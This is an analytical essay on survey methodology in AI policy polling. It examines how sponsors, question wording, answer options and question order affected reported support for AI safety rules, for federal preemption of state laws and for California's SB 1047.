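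Leading the Future spent $1.95 million on advertisements attacking Bores, and Public First Action's network spent about $600,000 supporting him. Leading the Future had launched with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that $20 million of the group's money came from the AI developer Anthropic. Most of the other donors are unknown, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* criticises the group for not naming them while demanding transparency from AI companies.

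Each network gave a reporter a poll, and the campaign of another candidate, George Conway, commissioned a third. The figures below come from Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The last row is 100% minus the four candidates' combined share.

| | Public First Action (for Bores) | Leading the Future (against Bores) | Conway campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | 11% |
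| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | not given |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | not given |
| Others and undecided | 30% | 47% | not given |

For Bores, the funder does predict the result. His supporters' poll had him in first place and his opponents' poll had him in third. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The margin of error for the difference between two polls is

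margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂ )

With shares of 20% and 11%, and 500 equally weighted respondents in each poll, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 4.5 points, half the actual gap of 9. Conway's campaign, which had less of a stake in the fight over AI, got the same 11% as Leading the Future, so the pro-safety poll's 20% looks like the outlier.

But the polls differ most on Lasher, by 13 points, and neither network was campaigning for him. A wish to make Bores look strong doesn't explain why Public First Action's poll also put Lasher, his rival, so much higher. Differences in method might explain it. Far more people chose one of the four candidates in Public First Action's poll, perhaps because the interviewers pressed undecided voters for a preference. The interviewers may also have described the candidates before asking. That would tend to help Bores and Lasher,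 both state legislators, more than Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, or Conway, a nationally known critic of Trump. Prediction markets had Lasher well ahead at the time, which fits 19% better than 6%.

A sponsor could have chosen such a method because it favoured the sponsor's candidate, or run several polls and shared the best one. Readers can't tell from the published numbers whether either happened or the polls differed only because of an honest difference in technique. The primary result doesn't settle the question either, because months of advertising separated the polls from the vote.

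Sponsors have more room to influence the results of issue polls than of election polls. Pollsters have a standard question for a primary (whom would you vote for today?), and the answers can eventually be compared with the election result. Questions about licensing AI models have no standard wording, and there is usually no vote to compare the answers with.

### Has anyone measured the effect of a sponsor?

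Research that isolates the sponsor's effect in issue polls on AI is hard to find. A good study would collect every poll on one policy over a few months, match them by population and wording, and see whether advocacy groups still got higher support than pollsters without a client. An experiment would be better. Researchers could ask several polling firms to test the same policy, tell half of them that the client supported it and half that the client opposed it, and compare the questionnaires as well as the answers.

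Comparing headline results alone can't show whether the funder predicts the result, because results vary so much between pollsters. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from different major pollsters, each with its own wording. The share of adults who said AI was moving too fast or should slow down ranged from 55% to 77%. If AIPI had published the 77% and a university the 55%, many people would have attributed the 22-point gap to the funder. You also can't identify a poll's sponsor from a high number. In AIPI's June 2026 poll, 86% wanted an off switch, and the same share supported independent safety standards in the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though the questions were different.

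Some sponsors benefit from accurate polls. The tobacco industry, whose message tests Marshall collected, needed accurate numbers to plan its campaigns. A group that polls for a press release has less reason to want accuracy, so the bias is likely to be greatest in the questions it chooses to publish.

### What disclosure would settle

Publishing every topline would answer the charge of selective release. CSAIP, a group that works on economic policy for AI, comes close in *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026). It tested 79 policies, presenting arguments for and against, and posted all the results. CSAIP worked with Blue Rose Research, the firm whose other AI survey ITIF attacked. CSAIP also acknowledges that some policies it considers adequate to the problem are unpopular, which a group that wanted only favorable numbers would not volunteer.

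Outsiders still can't tell whether "every topline" omits polls that a sponsor never published. Registration would solve this. Before fieldwork, the sponsor would deposit the full questionnaire, population, sample size and dates with an independent archive. Anyone could later compare the registered polls with the published ones and see which questions were missing.

A sponsor can skew the published result much more by choosing among question wordings than by choosing among repeated polls. AIPI's June 2026 poll had a margin of error of ±4.2 points, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 points (4.2 / 1.96). If a group asked the same question in five such polls and published only the highest figure, that figure would on average be 1.16 standard errors, or about 2.5 points, too high. With ten polls, it would be about 3.3 points too high, which is still far too little to turn a minority into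 86%. Wording, however, can move answers by 20 points or more, and a sponsor can test five wordings in a single afternoon.

A registered question can still be slanted. One remedy is for opponents to write the questionnaire together, as AIPI did in September 2024 with Dean Ball, a policy researcher sceptical of AI regulation. Another is to give random halves of the sample each side's preferred wording and publish both results. Either would answer the critics better than a list of donors, because even a complete record of Tallinn's grants can't show how many points, if any, his money added to a poll result.

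## Which questions were slanted, and how?

AIPI publishes the wording of its national polls, so readers can judge the questions themselves. The five polls discussed here date from May 2023 to June 2026. Several of their questions are clearly slanted, including the one behind AIPI's most prominent recent headline. Others include a fair argument for each side, and smaller majorities still supported regulation on those questions.

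### The faults in AIPI's questions

The most serious fault is stating a disputed claim as fact. The earliest questionnaire, the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Survey* (undated, but placed in 2023 by a reference to recent chip export controls), asked whether regulation should focus on "weaker but known threats" or "more dangerous but unknown threats". Respondents chose the unknown threats by 53% to 19%. But the two sides of this debate disagree about which threats are more dangerous, and the question labeled the unknown ones as more dangerous. Someone who thought biased hiring software was the greater danger had no suitable answer.

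AIPI did something similar in June 2026, when it asked respondents whether they agreed that "there is a serious risk of losing control" of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it. 84% agreed and 7% disagreed. A person who doubts the risk but wants Congress to look into it has to give one answer to two claims.

Another fault is to present the benefits of a safety option but not those of its alternative. In January 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts (*Generic Toplines*, 2026). Respondents chose between "No regulation", which left all responsibility for illegal activity with users, and "Regulatory guardrails", which required companies to adopt safety and security measures. Respondents preferred the guardrails by 81% to 8%, and by 78% to 8% in the national poll that June. The guardrails option listed the dangers it would prevent,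 including bioweapons and AI that evades human control, and mentioned no drawbacks. The "No regulation" option mentioned no benefits, such as faster medical research. It was also more extreme than the position of many opponents of new rules, who want to rely on existing law and companies' own testing.

A single word can also make an option more attractive. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) lists several questions that YouGov asked for AIPI that year. After reading brief arguments, 82% of respondents chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" and 8% chose speeding up. When the choice was between "slow down" and developing AI "more quickly", 72% chose slowing down and 12% chose faster development. People can act deliberately at any speed, so the first wording probably attracted some respondents who only wanted companies to be careful.

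The best-known result in the June 2026 poll, 86% support for a guaranteed "off switch", comes from a question that mentioned a benefit and no cost. In its report, AIPI acknowledges that the question "did not specify a mechanism" and then describes several possible ones, from licensing specialised AI hardware to cutting the power at a data centre. Hardware licensing would be a major intervention in the computer industry, whereas data centres can already be unplugged. Lawmakers can't tell from the 86% figure which of these mechanisms the public would accept.

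Other questions combined several policies. In June 2026 AIPI asked about allowing a local data centre whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, which could include safety requirements, security standards, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks and help for displaced workers. Someone who cared only about helping displaced workers could choose this option, and AIPI would count them as a supporter of guardrails.

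Combining policies doesn't always raise support, though. In the AI Policy Institute's January 2025 poll, *AIPI Toplines*, 56% supported giving the US AI Safety Institute a permanent basis in law and 12% opposed it. When AIPI then described a bill that would also create testing facilities, prize competitions, research datasets and international collaboration, support fell to 47% and opposition rose to 16%. Answers to such a question don't show which part people liked or disliked.

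AIPI also left out middle options. In the 2023 survey, 83% wanted AI progress to go slower and 17% wanted it to go faster, but respondents couldn't choose the current speed or say they weren't sure. The same people had just been asked whether it would be good if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", and only 50% agreed, while 33% disagreed and 17% weren't sure. In June 2026, 74% expected AI to become a more important political issue and 15% a less important one, with no option for "about the same".

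### Agreement and question order

Three of AIPI's highest results in June 2026 came from agree/disagree questions. One was about the off switch, one was about the risk of losing control, and one said that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it (82% agreed, 8% disagreed). Agree/disagree questions encourage acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever the pollster proposes.

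Schuman and Presser describe many split-sample experiments on such effects in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). In one, about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another group, 57% agreed with the opposite statement, that social conditions were more to blame. If everyone had answered consistently, the two figures would have added up to about 100% instead of 117%, so the format inflated each by about 8 points on average. Correcting for an effect of that size would lower support for the off switch from 86% to 78%. The effect varies from question to question, but it would have to be several times larger to remove the majority.

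Earlier questions can affect answers to later ones even more. Schuman and Presser also discuss a 1948 experiment in which interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should admit communist reporters. About 37% said yes when this question came first. When it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters, 73% said yes, presumably because people wanted to be consistent.

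By this standard, the order of AIPI's June 2026 questions looks bad. AIPI asked 13 questions about AI, two of which mentioned bioweapons, cyberattacks and nuclear attacks, before asking whether respondents were excited about AI's growth or concerned about "the risks". It found that 56% were concerned and 18% were excited.

But AIPI's other polls don't show that this order raised concern. In January 2026 the same question came after only three others about AI, and 65% were concerned. In January 2025 a slightly different version came first, and 50% were concerned. These polls covered different populations at different times, so they can't rule out an effect.

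Responses on export controls hint more strongly at an order effect. In January 2026, AIPI asked about these controls in its first AI question, and 50% supported them while 23% opposed them. In June, AIPI used identical wording but put the question after ten others, mostly about AI safety. Support was 64% and opposition 16%. The order may have contributed to this change, but so may the move from ten districts to a national sample, or events between January and June. Support for cybersecurity requirements, which both polls also asked about in identical wording, rose only from 68% to 70%.

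The Pew Research Center (2025) has a better way to ask about people's general feelings. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. It also rotates the first two answers, so neither benefits from always coming first.

### How much did the slant add?

AIPI says in its June 2026 report that it tested several subjects "in multiple framings using split-sample experiments". That would be the right method, but the topline shows no split samples. AIPI lists a smaller number of respondents for questions only some people answered, such as whom they voted for in 2024. It lists no smaller number for any policy question, so the whole sample seems to have answered all of them. Comparing the framings is still useful, although the comparison isn't a randomized experiment and the framings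 describe somewhat different policies.

| Choice in AIPI's June 2026 poll | For more oversight | Other side | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% | 8% | +70 |
| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | +50 |
| Review like that for new drugs, or light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | +48 |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | +43 |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | +38 |
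| Safety-testing bill, with arguments for and against | 71% | 13% | +58 |
| Formal safety review, with arguments for and against | 65% | 19% | +46 |
| National security testing, with arguments for and against | 59% | 23% | +36 |

The guardrails question produced by far the largest lead, almost twice the smallest. When AIPI replaced "no regulation" with an option closer to what opponents propose, such as voluntary review or company-led standards, the opposing side's share rose from 8% to between 20% and 24%. A majority still supported more oversight in every version.

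The questions with arguments for and against are among AIPI's best. AIPI told respondents that supporters of a safety-testing bill thought it would prevent large-scale harm and stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe technology, and that opponents thought it would slow innovation and give the government too much control. Both arguments are short and familiar to anyone who follows the debate. The question about national security testing is slightly worse, because AIPI listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks in the description before giving either side's argument. Yet that question had the lowest support of the eight.

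In January 2025 AIPI asked about the same proposal twice, first without opposing arguments and then with them. The first question described mandatory cybersecurity standards to protect advanced AI from theft by foreign adversaries, and 68% were in favour and 9% against. The second presented both sides' arguments, including the objection that the standards would be burdensome and deter innovation. Support fell to 64% and opposition rose to 15%, so net support fell from 59 points to 49. The true effect of adding the arguments may be larger, because the same people answered both questions and some may have wanted to stay consistent.

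A commenter in an online discussion of one AIPI poll objected that many of its long, multi-paragraph questions favoured caution, but doubted that different wording could reverse the results, because plenty of short questions pointed the same way. The 2023 survey supports both points, and its question about "weaker" threats is an example of a long question that favours caution. Short questions can also be slanted, though, like the single-sentence one that offered only "faster" or "slower". The two-sided questions are better evidence that slant didn't create the majorities, because respondents chose more oversight even after reading a reason not to.

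### A neutral version of the guardrails question

The choice between guardrails and no regulation is worth rewriting because AIPI relies on it so heavily. A fairer version might read:

> Which comes closer to your view about the most advanced AI models?
>
> - The federal government should require companies to pass safety tests before releasing these models, even if some useful products arrive later.
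> - The federal government should leave safety testing to the companies, even if they miss some dangers.
> - I don't know enough to say.

This version covers one policy, testing before release, whereas AIPI's guardrails option combined safety measures, security standards and protections against extreme risks. It also drops the word "guardrails", which sounds good without making clear what the law would require.

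The second answer is now a position that real opponents hold. They can prefer company testing without endorsing no regulation at all. Both answers include the words "safety" and "testing" or "tests", so those words don't help only one side.

Each answer also has a deliberately mild downside, because a pollster could tilt the question again by contrasting a delayed cancer drug with a missed software bug, or a delayed phone app with a bioweapon. People on both sides of the debate should check whether the downsides seem comparable.

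AIPI offered "Not sure", but someone who has never thought about AI testing may find "I don't know enough to say" easier to choose. The pollster should also show the first two answers in reverse order to half of the respondents. AIPI labelled its answers "Option A" and "Option B", which suggests that everyone saw them in the same order.

AIPI could measure the effect of the rewrite by giving the original question to a random half of its sample and the rewrite to the other half. With a sample like the one in June 2026, each half would have about 500 people. If support were 78% with the original and 65% with the rewrite, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7.5 points, after accounting for weighting. AIPI could detect that 13-point drop, but could easily miss one of 4 or 5 points.

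### Do AIPI's headlines match its questions?

Most of the percentages in AIPI's headlines match its toplines, but its descriptions of them are less reliable. In the June 2026 report, AIPI writes that its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached". But the three questions it discusses under that statement (guardrails versus no regulation, guardrails versus a ban, and a ban versus no regulation) contain no counterarguments.

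A chart in the same report is titled "Among Republicans, every oversight measure tested clears 65%", but it leaves out several measures that don't. Among Republicans, 62% preferred required review to voluntary review, 61% preferred government-led standards, and only 49% supported working with other countries on shared safety standards. AIPI had given a fairly strong argument against international standards, which was that they could hold back American companies while China continued without restrictions.

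*Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), a press release from the AI Policy Institute, misleads in a different way. It claims that a local data centre gets "majority support" once it comes with guardrails. That is true only when the alternative is a data centre without AI rules, in which case respondents preferred the one with guardrails by 73% to 6%. That question gave people who didn't want a data centre at all no way to say so. When respondents could also choose no data centre, 47% accepted one with guardrails and 38% wanted none. The headline's claim that opposition fell, from 57% to 38%, is accurate.

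AIPI's release about its January 2026 polls was selective, but AIPI didn't hide the other results. The release led with 81% support for guardrails and left out a much closer result about state laws. In the House districts, 49% wanted states to keep their power to regulate AI even if the federal government also regulated it, while 37% wanted federal law to override state laws. AIPI linked to the full topline results, where a reporter could have found this.

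There are also simple mistakes. The AI Policy Institute's launch release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% further down. It also reports that voters preferred slowing AI development to speeding it up by 72% to 8%, figures that Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) repeated. The Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development* reported 82% to 8%, as does the institute's homepage. AI Impacts lists one question at 82% to 8% and another at 72% to 12%, so the release may have combined figures from the two. Slowing still had a large lead, but "go slowly and deliberately" is a weaker position than wanting AI development to slow down.

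### Why did the Institute for Family Studies get 9 to 1 and 3 to 1?

The Institute for Family Studies has polled repeatedly on federal preemption of state AI laws. Its reported margins differ greatly, mainly because it asked about different things.

The 3-to-1 result comes from the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). In June 2025 YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported legislation that would "block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Of these, 18% supported it, 55% opposed it and 27% weren't sure. The question is short, has balanced answer options and describes the main effect of the bill that had just passed the House, but it gives no reason for the policy, such as the difficulty of complying with 50 different state laws.

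In September 2025, the Institute for Family Studies published *Americans Want A.I. Safeguards By a 9-to-1 Margin*. Its poll asked 2,000 adults whether Congress should put first preventing state AI laws that "could burden tech companies and slow industry growth" or passing guardrails to protect children from "addiction, sexual exploitation, and suicide". Ninety percent chose protecting children.

The institute followed good practice by randomising the order of the answers and publishing the full wording. But protecting children and helping technology companies grow aren't opposites. Congress could pass a strict national child-safety law that also overrode state laws, and someone who wanted that would probably pick the answer about protecting children. The question shows that people care more about children's safety than about the growth of technology companies, which hardly anyone disputes,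 but it doesn't measure how many people oppose preemption.

Only two people answered "I don't know" in September, compared with 27% who weren't sure in June. Without that 27%, June respondents opposed preemption by about 3 to 1, so the drop in uncertain answers doesn't explain the whole jump. The comparison with child exploitation and suicide is a much better explanation for the rest.

The Institute for Family Studies later described this question inaccurately. In a note published with its *Poll* in November 2025, it wrote that the September alternative had been legislation to "advance and subsidize the AI industry, such as preemption", but the September question didn't mention subsidies. The institute also counted the September survey as one of two earlier polls that had found overwhelming opposition to preemption.

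The November poll asked about blocking states from regulating AI through a provision in "a military spending bill", which 57% opposed and 19% supported. Some opponents may have objected to putting AI policy in a military bill, but the result was so close to June's that this detail probably made little difference.

The word "block" may have mattered more. Schuman and Presser discuss a 1940 experiment in which 62% of Americans said the country should not allow public speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. The two policies are identical, but fewer people endorsed the harsher verb. AIPI's January 2026 poll used softer wording than the institute's, and support for preemption was higher.

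| Poll | How the pollster described preemption | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Family Studies, June 2025 | "Block states" for ten years | 18% | 55% | 27% |
| Institute for Family Studies, November 2025 | "Block states" through a military spending bill | 19% | 57% | 24% |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | States "should not be allowed to regulate AI" | 33% | 52% | 15% |
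| AI Policy Institute, January 2026 | Only federal regulation, which overrides state laws | 37% | 49% | 14% |

AIPI's respondents lived in toss-up districts, so wording isn't the only possible reason for the gap. Still, opposition exceeded support in all four questions, by ratios from about 3 to 1 down to 1.3 to 1. The last question is also closer to what many supporters of preemption want, which is to replace state laws with federal ones.

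A third answer option can also change how much support a poll appears to show. In June 2026 AIPI added the option of letting states regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation", and 50% chose it. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules, and 16% wanted to bar them from regulating. AIPI combined the first two groups and reported that 70% wanted states to retain some authority. A supporter of preemption could instead add the 50% to the 16% and report that 66% would let state authority end once Congress acts. Both sums are correct, but they count the 50% on opposite sides.

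The institute's January 2026 survey of almost 6,200 people, for which it sought neutral wording, is better designed than the September poll. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) tested five anonymous quotations in random order, three from supporters of rapid AI development (Sam Altman, Marc Andreessen and David Sacks) and two from critics (Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV). They also asked when companies should face major fines, and the answers suggest that respondents were not all simply agreeing with everything. While 70% favoured fines if an AI system persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, only 43% did if it gave a student wrong answers.

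Toscano and Stone's interpretation is less neutral. They conclude that Americans are sceptical of "accelerationism", yet more people agreed than disagreed with each of the three pro-AI quotations, including Sacks's call to remove red tape (35% to 21%). They also report that 62% think states should be "free to regulate" AI, which makes state laws sound good about as much as "block" makes preemption sound bad.

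The Institute for Family Studies went back to ratios in May 2026 with *By 20 to 1, Americans Want the White House to Safety Test*, which reported that 82% of voters supported a White House proposal to vet AI systems for safety and 4% opposed it. The article doesn't print the exact question. A ratio this large also depends heavily on the small number of opponents. If 5% had opposed the proposal, the headline would have been 16 to 1, and if 3% had, 27 to 1. The gap between support and opposition was 78 points, slightly smaller than the 80 points in the 9-to-1 poll.

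AIPI asked about a similar White House proposal a month later, but told respondents that opponents feared red tape, slower innovation and too much government control over AI products. Support was 65% and opposition 19%, a ratio of about 3.4 to 1.

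## How much did wording change support for California's SB 1047?

In 2024, supporters and opponents of SB 1047, an AI safety bill in California, both paid for polls about it. Two of the rival polls took place four days apart, so they come closer to isolating the effect of wording than AIPI's national polls do.

Senator Wiener wrote SB 1047 to prevent catastrophes such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack causing more than $500 million in damage. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that the bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, and versions of those models that someone had spent more than $10 million adapting. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut the model down. The bill left the details of the plan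 to the developer. The attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules.

The bill changed while pollsters were still asking about it. On 15 August Wiener amended it to replace a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, with a smaller board of experts. The amended bill let the attorney general sue only if a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, a change Anthropic had requested. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the final version on 29 September, objecting that it applied strict standards to large systems even when they performed basic functions (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024).

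### Seven polls in four months

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, paid for the first poll, David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024). *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) reports the results of a poll by Bold Decision, a firm hired by the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill. AIPI ran three polls alone and a fourth with Dean Ball. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, bought questions in a national YouGov survey.

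| Dates (2024) | Sponsor | Sample | What respondents read about the bill | For | Against | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–22 May | Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm | 800 likely voters in California | Safety tests and safeguards, no objections | 77% | not given | at least +54 |
| 9 July | AIPI | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability, arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% | +39 |
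| 4–5 August | AIPI | 1,000 voters in California | Probably the same as in July | 65% | 25% | +40 |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 1,005 likely voters in California | A new agency, fines and companies leaving, no arguments in favour | 28% | 46% | −18 |
| Late August (published) | AIPI | Californians | Same opening description as in July | 70% | not given | at least +40 |
| 11–13 September | Economic Security Project Action | 1,136 registered voters nationwide | Nearly the same as in May | 78% | 12% | +66 |
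| 13–14 September | AIPI with Dean Ball | 1,018 likely voters in California | Jointly written description and arguments | 62% | 25% | +37 |

(Where a sponsor's opposition figure is missing, the table assumes that everyone who didn't support the bill opposed it, which gives the lowest possible net support.)

The May poll and the national poll in September described the bill in almost the same way. In May, David Binder Research told respondents, without mentioning costs, that companies would have to test their most powerful systems before release. If a test showed that a system could cause a catastrophe, such as a biological weapon or a shutdown of the power grid, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or answer to the attorney general. In September, YouGov first told respondents that the legislature had passed the bill.

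The two surveys differed in almost everything else. David Binder Research contacted Californians from the voter file by phone, email and text message, in English and Spanish, while YouGov surveyed voters across the country online. Yet support was 77% in one and 78% in the other. The effects of these differences might have cancelled out, but the simplest explanation is that similar wording produced similar answers.

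Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) led with a slightly higher number from a second question, which asked whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill and had no "not sure" option. Forcing a choice reduced the bill's lead from 66 points on the first question to 60 on the second, apparently because most of the 10% who had been unsure chose "reject". When AIPI asked Californians the same thing in July with a "not sure" option, 52% wanted Newsom to sign, 14% wanted a veto, and 34% were not sure.

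### Did support rise over the summer?

Lovely (2024) wrote in *Californians Want Controls on AI*, a newspaper column criticising the veto, that support in statewide polls had risen over time. In AIPI's polls, support rose from 59% in July to 65% in early August, but opposition also rose, from 20% to 25%, so net support hardly changed. The main change was in the share of people who weren't sure, which fell from 22% to 10%.

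The same thing may explain why support rose for the bill's individual provisions. Between the two polls, support rose from 74% to 83% for requiring safety measures, from 73% to 83% for cybersecurity protections, and from 70% to 80% for holding developers liable for catastrophic harm. News coverage could have helped more people form an opinion, or the panel or the way the survey displayed "not sure" could have changed.

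AIPI used the early August poll to argue against Anthropic's proposed amendments. In that poll, 69% wanted the law to enforce safety standards before any harm occurred, while 17% preferred to hold companies liable only afterwards. Respondents also wanted to keep the Frontier Model Division, by 56% to 16%. Wiener's amendments went against the majority on both points. But AIPI's late August question opened with the same sentence about safety tests and liability as its July question, so respondents couldn't have learned from that sentence that the bill had become weaker. The 70% who supported the bill were judging a short description that fitted both versions.

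AIPI also made its July result sound better than it was. Its *New Poll* claimed that support was "even higher" among independents than among all voters, but 51% of independents supported the bill, compared with 59% of all voters. It put tech workers in the headline because 64% of them supported the bill, but didn't give the number of tech workers in the sample. Future of Life Institute's *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024) described the 59% as "broad and overwhelming support", which is an exaggeration because two in five people opposed the bill or weren't sure.

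### The Chamber's question

Bold Decision made three statements before asking Californians whether they supported the bill. The first was that SB 1047 would create a state agency "to determine how AI models can be developed". This was partly true, because the bill still included the Frontier Model Division, which Wiener removed three days after the survey ended. But developers would have designed their own safety plans, so the agency would have had much less control than the statement implied.

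The second statement, the worst part of the question, was that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't carry out "orders from state bureaucrats". A company that spends over $100 million training one model isn't a small startup in any ordinary sense, and Brookings calls the idea that the bill applied directly to startups potentially the most widespread misrepresentation of it. Startups might have suffered indirectly, for example if larger companies had stopped releasing free models for them to build on. Bold Decision could have presented that as an opponent's argument, but instead it presented the threat of fines for small startups as fact.

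The third statement was that "some" say burdensome rules like these could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California. Opponents did make this argument. Nine days after the survey, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy/Industry, Study Concludes* (2024) publicised a consultancy's conclusion that large parts of the state's AI industry would close or leave. Researchers at leading AI companies dismissed the idea of an exodus when a reporter asked them. A balanced question could still include the claim, and AIPI had included it in July.

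Bold Decision's omissions probably mattered as much as the wording it included. Its question doesn't contain the word "safety" or mention tests or catastrophes. Anyone who hadn't already heard of the bill would have read that it would punish startups and lead to job losses, but nothing about how it might benefit Californians. It is a little surprising that 28% still supported it.

The preceding question added to the slant. Bold Decision told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years, then asked how important it was for the state to lead the industry. (California had about 18 million jobs at the time.) 80% called leadership very or somewhat important. Respondents then read that SB 1047 could drive the industry away.

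Rosenblatt then reported that voters "express great concern" that bills like SB 1047 would hold back innovation and hurt jobs. None of the five questions in the memo asked voters whether they had that concern. Bold Decision had raised it in the preamble that respondents read.

### AIPI's question

In July, AIPI told respondents that the bill would require developers of advanced AI to conduct safety tests, and would make them liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they hadn't taken appropriate precautions. It then gave supporters' arguments about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and opponents' arguments about innovation, red tape, companies leaving the state, and harm to small developers and to open-source developers, who release their models for anyone to download and modify.

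This description of the bill is far better, but it's incomplete. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) didn't mention the new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. When AIPI asked about the division separately, 53% supported it, the lowest figure for any provision in the survey. AIPI also didn't mention that the bill at that stage let the attorney general sue over negligent safety practices before any harm had occurred. Both omissions made the bill sound milder. But AIPI also left out the $100 million threshold, which would probably have reassured people worried about small companies.

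The opponents' case may also have been less persuasive because AIPI included their accusation that supporters were "fear mongering", which is more of an insult than a reason to vote against a bill. But AIPI put the opponents' case second, so it was the last thing people read before answering.

### Wiener's charge and the Chamber's defence

The Chamber got its result into Politico's California newsletter shortly before the final votes on the bill. The American Prospect reported that the Chamber published the full results only later that day. Wiener called the question "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen" and said it described a bill nobody had written. Denise Davis, speaking for the Chamber, replied that the question came directly from language in the bill and highlighted the financial penalties developers could face.

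Davis's defence addresses whether the bill had penalties, but not who would have had to pay them or why the pollster left out the bill's purpose. The American Prospect judged the Chamber slightly too harshly because it compared the question with the amended bill, which gave the attorney general less power to sue, but that doesn't excuse the claim about small startups.

Wiener was right to object to the wording, which was badly slanted, but this was an advocacy poll, not a push poll in AAPOR's sense. An anonymous Democratic strategist with no role in the bill called the question "really badly biased" and thought AIPI's was much fairer.

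Teri Olle, a director at one of the bill's co-sponsors, Economic Security California, called the Chamber's poll "questionable at best and devious at worst" and pointed out that even its leading questions hadn't produced a majority against the bill. Two weeks later Economic Security Project Action, whose press release quotes her, asked its own national question. It was much more accurate than the Chamber's, but it was also one-sided because it included no argument against the bill.

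### The poll that AIPI wrote with an opponent

By September, opponents had dismissed the favourable polls as biased because groups sympathetic to the bill had funded or run them, according to Lovely. In response, AIPI's director, Daniel Colson, wrote a questionnaire with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Ball favoured AI development and was sceptical of regulating it.

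AIPI says it wanted to answer criticism of the earlier research. Ball's reasons for taking part are less clear, because AIPI's press release doesn't quote him and he doesn't seem to have published his own account of the poll. But an opponent who thinks pollsters have misrepresented his side has an obvious reason to accept an offer to write its arguments.

The joint description was less flattering to the bill than AIPI's earlier one. It mentioned audits, certifying compliance, lawsuits by the attorney general and a new state board to regulate large models. The word "regulate" slightly overstated the role of the board, which would issue guidance and update the thresholds for coverage. The opponents' case changed even more. The accusation of fear-mongering and the warnings about red tape and companies leaving were replaced by a warning that the bill could concentrate power in the AI industry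 by harming open-source AI, which opponents considered essential for competition and safety research.

One change may have helped the bill. The supporters' argument came first in July, but this time it came last, with a warning about cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The result was 62% in favour and 25% against, a lead of 37 points. AIPI's own question had produced leads of 39 and 40 points, so letting an opponent help with the wording barely changed the main result. This is good evidence that slanted wording in AIPI's earlier question hadn't created the majority.

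Ball's influence is clearer in the later questions. Respondents read fuller arguments from each side, including the opponents' view that lawmakers should focus on AI's current harms and leave long-term risks to the national government. They then read who supported and who opposed the bill.

| Question in the joint poll | For the bill | Against | Net support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you support or oppose the bill? | 62% | 25% | +37 |
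| Whose arguments do you agree with more? | 54% | 28% | +26 |
| Which side do you agree with, given who is on it? | 48% | 33% | +15 |

These questions measured different things, so the decline doesn't prove that support fell by 22 points as people learned more. Someone can agree with an opponent's argument and still want the bill to pass. But AIPI's earlier polls suggest that asking about arguments instead of the bill doesn't fully explain the first drop in the table, from +37 to +26. In July the supporters' arguments led by 41 points, slightly more than the bill itself, and in early August they led by 54. In the joint poll they led by only 26. The opponents' arguments seem to have done better once an opponent helped write them.

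The names probably mattered too, especially to Democrats. The opponents included Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, both Democrats, while the supporters included Elon Musk, who had endorsed Donald Trump that July. Over the three questions, the share of Democrats on the bill's side fell from 68% to 61% to 50%, while the share of Republicans went from 53% to 46% to 47%. The last question also repeated arguments about innovation and startups, so the names may not explain the whole change.

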